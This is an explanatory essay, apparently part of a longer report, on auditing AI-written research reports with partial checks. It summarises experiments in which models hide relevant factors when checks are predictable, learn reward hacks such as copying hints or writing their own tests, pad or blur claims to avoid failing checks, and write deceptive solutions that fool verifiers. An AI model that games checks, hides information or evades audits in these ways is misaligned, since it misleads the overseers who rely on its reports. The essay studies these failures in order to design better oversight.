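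The program is built to find the best strategy. To test whether real models would find it too, Zhang and colleagues gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a menu of possible ratings that included honest ratings, all zeros and all high ratings. When the menu showed each option's expected reward, the models overwhelmingly chose all zeros under the proportional rule and honest ratings under the rule that ignored ratings. But Zhang and colleagues had told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so this mostly tested whether they could find the largest number.

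Without the printed rewards, the models followed the incentives much less, even though the prompt stated that factors rated 0 are "essentially never audited". But in games with several rounds and a running score, they hid more under the proportional rule. The effect was clearer in longer games with the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhang and colleagues describe the evidence from these games as directional. It would be unwise to assume that future models will be as slow to work out the rule.

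The models' ratings could also be badly wrong even when they had no incentive to hide anything. One question described an interview in which a woman, Helen, did badly on the maths and a man, John, did well, then asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated gender 0, but its answer changed when the researchers changed the gender factor. A checker who followed the model's ratings would never have tested gender, so a minimum rate of random checks also helps against honest mistakes.

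### From reported factors to claims in prose

The writer of a report also influences where a checker looks by choosing what goes in the summary, what to call a key finding and how confident each sentence sounds. If the officer draws all ten checks from the summary, they won't catch a false figure that appears only in chapter six. Asking the system to list its weakest claims is still useful, but the officer shouldn't use all ten checks on that list.

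The 10% figure doesn't apply here. Zhang and colleagues' program hid factors only to avoid a small loss from noise, so a small chance of a test was enough to change its ratings. A writer that wants to please its reader could gain much more from reporting a false saving of $40,000. If the officer makes two of the ten checks random, each minor claim in the Norvale report has only about a 0.7% chance of selection. Even if checks always caught false claims, honesty would be the better choice for the writer only if the loss from being caught were at least 139 times the gain from going undetected.

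The officer also has an advantage over Zhang and colleagues' checker, because the officer can find the claims that the report's conclusions depend on without the writer's help. But the researchers fixed the list of factors before the model rated them, while a report's writer also produces the list of claims, and can lengthen it, make its items vague or leave some out.

The noise in the experiment corresponds to a checker who sometimes rejects true claims. If the system admits that its winter figures come from one weak source, the admission attracts a check, and the officer may reject the claim because nothing else confirms it. A writer who keeps quiet about weak sources would score better. An officer who wants honest warnings should therefore not count an unconfirmed claim against a writer who flagged it as uncertain. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on arms verification, similarly notes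 that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms.

### Checking where a lie would pay

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out the best audits for an agency that pays people according to what they claim about themselves. One example is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit with a $2,000 asset limit. The agency announces the chance of an audit for each kind of claim, and applicants then claim whatever pays best. If several outcomes are possible, the researchers assume the worst one for the agency.

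In Das and colleagues' simplest case, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and an applicant caught making a false claim loses 4. Someone entitled to 1 gains 1 by lying successfully. If an audit catches the lie, they end up with 2 − 4 = −2, which is 3 less than if they had been honest. The inspection game's formula gives a threshold audit rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%, the same as in their model.

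When the audit rate is just below 25%, every applicant entitled to 1 lies, and when it is just above 25%, none do. Crossing that threshold raises the agency's own payoff, in the same units, from 0.25 to almost 1.9. Raising the audit rate another ten percentage points lowers the payoff by only 0.05, so an officer who has only a rough idea of the gain and loss should aim well above the estimated threshold.

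In this example, the best policy never audits people who claim the lower payment, because nobody gains by making that claim falsely. In Zhang and colleagues' result, the low ratings needed checks, because models under the proportional rule gain by claiming less. In both cases, checks belong where a false statement would benefit whoever makes it. In the Norvale report, a false claim would probably favour the recommendation, so the officer has more reason to check the saving than an admission that chargers are expensive. A minimum rate of random checks is for cases where the officer has guessed wrong about which way a false claim would lean.

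In the model, a fixed number of audits also catches a smaller share of liars as more people lie. With 280 applicants and the payments above, if the agency can afford 70 audits or fewer, no way of dividing them rules out everybody claiming the higher payment. The agency does best by using all its audits on that claim. By the same reasoning, if all 280 claims in a report might be false, ten checks would deter the writer only if the penalty were more than 28 times the gain.

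If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve the audit rate and people will behave the same way. Das and colleagues mention that Virginia charges toll evaders the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, catching about one evader in 20 is enough to deter evasion.

These results depend on two assumptions that may not hold for AI writers. Das and colleagues assume that an audited liar always loses at least what the lie was worth, which is false if the only consequence is a correction. They also assume that an audit always reveals any lie in what it checks, and they leave unreliable checks to future work.

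### What happened when officials expected an audit

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested announced audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Before construction began, he told 283 randomly chosen villages that the government's audit agency would audit their projects, which raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%. After construction, engineers dug samples from the roads to estimate the materials used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimates with what each village said it had spent.

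On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. Telling officials that an audit was certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in those villages.

An audit that is certain to happen may still catch nothing, so it may not produce the honesty that the simple game predicts. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and couldn't have proved theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and the main penalty was the embarrassment of having the results read out at a public meeting. Similarly, an officer who opens every link in a report without reading the pages has checked every claim but is still unlikely to catch a false one.

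Project officials in the audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which Olken treats as suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption can replace another. Hiring a relative presumably leaves fewer irregularities in the accounts than billing for gravel that was never delivered.

Audits may also weaken other checks. Olken invited villagers in some places to the meetings where officials explained their spending, with little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on his experiment and found that involving villagers greatly reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but that the effect disappeared where there was one. If everyone in Norvale's transport department knows that the officer is checking the report, the depot manager may not bother to mention that the buses last ten years instead of twelve.

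The experiment is a better guide to how a consultancy would respond to announced checks than to how an AI model would. Village officials know what they have stolen and have to live among their neighbours, and neither is true of a model. The experiment is still a reason to look for problems in whatever the checks don't cover.

### Padding and vague claims

The easiest way for a writer to avoid a check is to add more true claims. This padding makes a fixed number of errors harder to find, as the section on clean results described, and it also weakens the deterrent. If the Norvale report grows from 280 claims to 560 and the officer still makes ten checks, each claim's chance of being checked falls from 3.6% to 1.8%. If a check always catches a false claim, the loss needed to deter one rises from 27 to 55 times the gain.

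The officer could promise to check a fixed share of the claims, so that a longer report gets more checks, but would soon run out of time. Limiting the report's length is more practical. Suppose the writer gains 1 from a false claim that is missed and loses 9 from one that is caught, and each check of a false claim has a 60% chance of catching it. Ten random checks are then enough to deter a false claim in a report of just under 60 claims, but far too few in a report of 280.

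The officer could also draw claims in proportion to the money at stake, as auditors do with invoices. A chapter on the history of Norvale's depots would then take almost no checks away from the saving, because no money depends on that history. This works only if the officer decides what is at stake. It would also be a mistake to give the writer credit for every claim that passes, because easy claims would then earn the most credit, much as the bonus in Zhang and colleagues' experiment rewarded high ratings for irrelevant factors.

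Vague wording is harder to deal with. "Electric buses can deliver substantial annual savings" could persuade a reader almost as well as the $40,000 figure, but no evidence could show that it is wrong, so neither more frequent checks nor a bigger penalty makes any difference. Attribution can have the same effect. "Industry estimates put the saving at $40,000" is true if a single brochure gives that number, even if the number is wrong. Some statements, such as the remark about winter range, may never reach the officer's list because tools like Claimify leave out interpretations.

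An officer could fail every untestable statement that the report's conclusion depends on, but applying this rule carelessly would penalize honest uncertainty. "Published estimates run from $25,000 to $45,000, and none covers buses that drive as little as Norvale's" is uncertain, but a checker can test it by reading the estimates. If the officer failed that sentence along with the vague statement, the writer would be more likely to pass by giving a precise false figure, which ten checks would probably miss.

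A better rule is to fail a key claim only if its wording makes it impossible to test. The officer can ask the system to restate each key claim with a figure, a date, a place and a source, then pick claims to check at random from both this list and the whole report.

It's unclear whether current AI systems pad or blur their reports because they expect checks, since they also write long, hedged reports when nobody mentions checking. The city could find out by ordering many pairs of reports on the same questions, one with a warning about checks in the prompt and one without, and comparing them. Counting claims and vague sentences would be fairly quick. Showing that the warning had cut the error rate from 10% to 5% would take about 430 checked claims from each group, or roughly 240 hours of work in total at 17 minutes a claim.

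## What do models learn when they are trained against partial checks?

In an inspection game, the writer weighs the gain from a false claim against the risk of a check. A model in training can adapt to checks without making this comparison, because reinforcement learning scores its answers and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more common. Reward hacking happens when the model earns high scores without doing the task the developer meant the scores to measure.

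Suppose a developer trains a system on reports like Norvale's, and a program checks only the ten headline figures in each. Drafts in which the system looks up those figures score better than drafts in which it guesses, so looking them up becomes a habit. For the background claims, looking them up and guessing earn the same score, so training gives the system no reason to stop guessing. If the score also rewards detail, training makes guessing more common, because guessing is an easy way to add detail. The trained system therefore sources its headline figures more reliably than its background claims, even though it never planned to treat them differently.

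A system that learns to open sources for headline figures might instead start opening them for every figure. Experiments have produced both this outcome and the opposite.

### A checker that reads two digits

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatic checks as the reward), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task in which the check always covers the same part of the answer. A model receives six digits and a table that turns each digit into a pair of digits, so the correct answer has twelve digits, but the checker tests only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right two digits but has a mistake earlier on. Copying the hint is a hack because it passes the check with a wrong answer.

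In one experiment, a small language model was shown examples of correct solutions, copied hints and failing answers, then trained on the checker's score for 20 rounds. On new problems, the share of answers that passed the checker rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five runs.

A few hacks at the start don't always reduce correctness. In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the share of passing answers that were hacks before training. At 10%, correctness rose along with the pass rate. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Training reinforces hacks in proportion to their share of passing answers, so a large share tends to grow.

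The developer can't detect hacks from the pass rate. The paper includes a proof that the training record, including every answer and score, would look the same if every passing answer were correct. Detecting hacks therefore requires information from outside the checker.

The researchers added such information by auditing a random sample of the passing answers against all twelve digits, and they used the results to push the model away from hacks. When they audited every passing answer, 97.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 93.9% when they audited half and 95.2% when they audited a quarter, which took about 72 audits per run instead of 293. The three results are close enough that the order is probably noise.

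Every passing answer had some chance of being audited, as with a random floor. In another simulation, the audits covered a fixed set of answers. Hacking stayed common when the set was small, but as the set grew, hacking also fell among the answers outside it. So training can reduce unchecked errors if they are similar enough to the checked ones.

### Choosing which answers to audit

Random audits did much worse in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a four-billion-parameter model on LeetCode programming problems. A weak check ran either the problem's tests or a test function supplied in the answer, so the model could pass by writing its own test. A strong check always ran the real tests. At the start, about a quarter of the model's answers were hacks.

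At each of 40 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems. The researchers could run the strong check on only a third of the answers that passed the weaker one, and they tried several ways of choosing which answers to check. A caught hack scored −2.5, an answer that passed normally scored 3.5, and an ordinary failure scored 0.5.

| Answers that got the strong check | Share of answers that were hacks in the last ten steps |
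|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Passing answers picked at random | 46% to 56% |
| All passing answers to randomly picked problems | 36% to 52% |
| All passing answers to the problems with the fewest passes | 0% to 0.2% |

The ranges cover three runs, but the first row comes from a single run. Checking the problems with the fewest passes also took about half as many strong checks as either random method, because the budget shrank as fewer hacks passed.

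Training compares each answer with the 15 others to the same problem. If a hack is the only answer that passes, it scores far above the group's average, and training strongly reinforces it. If 15 of the 16 pass, each scores barely above average and is reinforced 15 times less. A strong check therefore prevents more harm when few answers pass.

The hack rate also understates how often models trained with random audits learned to supply their own tests. By the end of the runs that audited randomly picked problems, between 84% and 95% of all answers did so, including many whose solutions were correct. On a separate set of problems, only 1.9% of answers to the easiest third were hacks, because the solutions usually passed the real tests too, compared with 31.8% on the hardest third. Similarly, a report writer that fills in figures from memory could look harmless on well-known facts but make errors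 on less familiar ones, such as those about Norvale's buses.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of which answers to check. When a caught hack got 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure, checking the problems with the fewest passes left 46% of answers as hacks. Even a strong check on every passing answer left between 1.4% and 21.1% in three runs, whereas the −2.5 penalty left none. If every passing answer to a problem is a hack and each one gets 0.5, all 16 answers have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The −2.5 penalty scores hacks below honest failures, so training moves the model away from hacking. This suggests that withholding credit for false claims may be too weak a penalty when training a report writer.

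The checks also needed a minimum budget. With the same penalty, strong checks on a fifth of the passing answers were enough, but checks on a tenth left hacks at 40% and 45% in two runs.

### Why the random audits had different results

The inspection game's formula explains most of the difference. In the LeetCode experiment, an undetected hack scores 3 points more than an honest failure, and a caught hack scores 3 points less. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 3 ÷ (3 + 3), or 50%, for hacking to score worse on average than failing honestly. Random audits caught only a third of hacks, so the average hack scored 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure, and training kept reinforcing hacking.

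Moya and colleagues gave each caught hack more weight when audits were rarer. If they audited a quarter of the passing answers, each caught hack counted four times. They also scaled the whole correction to match the size of the training step, so it was about as strong with few audits as with many.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They had a smaller model play a number puzzle in which a pass scored 1.2 and an ordinary failure 0.2, with strong checks on 28% of passing answers. When they audited randomly picked problems and scored caught hacks at −0.8, half of the answers were still hacks at the end. When they instead audited individual answers at random and lowered the score for a caught hack to about −5.9 to make up for the hacks they missed, fewer than 1% of answers were hacks at the end.

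However, models trained with large, rare penalties solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than models trained with checks on the problems with the fewest passes. The researchers attribute this gap to the randomness of the corrections, since checking every passing answer barely reduced performance.

Scaling the penalty doesn't always work either. Many training methods divide each score by the spread of scores in its group, which limits the effect of any one penalty. With that step included, 19% of answers were still hacks under the −5.9 penalty. Li and colleagues also tried an adapted version of the correction from the digits experiment, and hacking rose to 65%. Both results come from single runs, and the adaptation changed the original method considerably. Still, the correction may have worked on digits partly because the task was simple.

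A developer who checks ten random claims in a 280-claim report would have a far smaller checking budget than either experiment used. A cap on penalties could also rule out the very large penalty that the inspection game requires when checks are this rare.

### What factuality rewards do to long answers

Research on factuality rewards is closer to report writing. The reward comes from software that splits an answer into claims and looks for evidence on each one. The software checks every claim, but the check is still partial because it usually covers only whether a claim has support, not whether the claim is useful or answers the question.

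In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with VeriScore, the claim-scoring method described earlier. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. For the last column, a language model compared each answer with the original model's and picked the better one.

| What the reward measured | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
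|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, plus overall quality and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The reward for the share and number of supported claims produced the most accurate but least useful answers. In an early experiment, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A Norvale report like this could avoid the question of winter range and accurately describe how batteries work. Adding a judge of quality and relevance fixed most of the problem but lowered accuracy by a few points.

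The evidence on whether such models make fewer claims is mixed. Chen and colleagues say that rewarding accuracy alone led to shorter, less detailed answers, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. But in their table, that reward increased the number of supported claims, while total claims fell from about 46 to 40. The reward formula may explain the increase, because it divides supported claims by total claims plus one, so a single true claim scores only 0.5 and fifty true claims score 0.98. A simpler method, training the model on the most accurate of several sampled answers, reduced supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

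Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the same Llama model with five published methods, including this one. Apart from two small exceptions, none was significantly better than the original model. One method had rewarded short answers to quiz questions. The resulting model averaged 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6 before training, and had the highest share of supported claims in the biography test. Another model answered fewer questions, which raised its accuracy on the ones it attempted without increasing the number it got right. A third model wrote longer biographies with a smaller share of supported claims.

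Amatya and colleagues also found that the reward in Chen and colleagues' method rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, so a model could earn more reward by adding them. This doesn't show that training taught the model to do so. By Amatya and colleagues' relevance filter, the trained model's biographies had about 1.1 such claims each, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model's. They trained each method only once, with less training than the original papers used, so the larger gains in the original study could still be real.

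*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is about systems that describe a language model's internal activity in words. When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer of them, apparently because the text became vaguer and more hedged. A model that writes reports could adapt in the same way by replacing "an electric bus saves $40,000 a year" with "electric buses are often cheaper to run", which would almost never fail a check.

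Developers have tried to block these ways of evading checks one at a time. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, penalises phrases such as "a red or orange car", but only above an allowance that grows with the caption's length, which leaves room for honest uncertainty. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a penalty for excessive length and a reward for readability. However, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models trained to stay faithful to their sources learn to copy them, and that common defences only shift the hacking to another form.

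Training can also make answers longer when no facts are checked. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compares creative-writing models trained with different rewards. A model trained on another model's scores wrote answers about 45% longer than those from the paper's own method, with seven times as much unnecessary explanation or self-praise.

Some developers now use factuality rewards to train deep research systems. In *Thomson* (2026), software extracts claims from each paragraph of a report, compares them with evidence and with one another, and averages the results over all the claims. The average gives the $40,000 saving and the age of a bus depot equal weight, so padding a report with minor true claims raises the score without correcting any errors. The system's other rewards, including one for relevance, may limit this.

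### Training the checker as well

All the experiments above trained the writer against a fixed checker. In an earlier approach, prover-verifier games, the checker learns too. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, trained a small "verifier" to recognise correct solutions to school maths problems. A larger "prover" learned to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier and, in a separate role, wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier then learned from these attempts.

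Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. Although the verifier was a program, people with little time also became more accurate at judging honest solutions. But they became worse at judging deceptive solutions, so training a model to convince a checker can also produce errors that people miss. Training the verifier requires problems with known answers, and few questions in the Norvale report have them.

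### How far the results apply to reports

The basic mechanism should apply to reports, because it requires only that some errors pass the check and that training reinforces whatever passes. The percentages probably don't carry over.

The strong checks on code and digits were quick and almost always right, but checks on research reports are slow and, as Huang and colleagues found, often wrong. Li and colleagues warn that a strong check that misses some kinds of error would push a model towards those errors. For example, if a program accepts every figure that appears on the cited page, training won't discourage a model from copying figures from the wrong row. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) argues that long reports rarely have a single reliable verifier, since they can succeed or fail separately on evidence, coverage, contradictions and coherence.

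The hacks were also unusually uniform. On LeetCode, nearly every hack involved writing a test function, and in the digits task, the prompt supplied the shortcut. Catching a few hacks therefore discouraged all of them. Errors in reports are more varied, including misread tables, dropped qualifiers and outdated figures, and penalizing one kind may do little to reduce the others.

The best method on LeetCode also used many audits, about 1,350 strong checks per run. At the experts' pace of 17 minutes per check, it would take more than 380 hours to remove one hack from a small model. Both teams used models with four billion parameters or fewer and trained them briefly, and nobody has tested whether the hacks would return later.

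Checking where few answers pass might still help with reports. A developer could have a system write 16 reports on the same question and run a quick search for a source behind each key claim. If only one report has a source for the claim that Eastmere's buses cope with the cold, that source is worth reading carefully. Early in the LeetCode runs, strong checks on problems with few passes caught a hack 55% to 63% of the time, compared with 44% to 46% for randomly picked problems. Nobody has tested whether rare successes are equally suspicious in research reports.

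The transport officer usually can't find out which checks a developer used in training. If the developer rewarded claims that a web search seemed to support, most claims will pass when the officer repeats that search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training against one set of verification software may bias a model towards that software's quirks. The officer will probably learn more from checks that are hard to automate, such as phoning Eastmere's depot or reading the cited study to see how far its buses drove each year.
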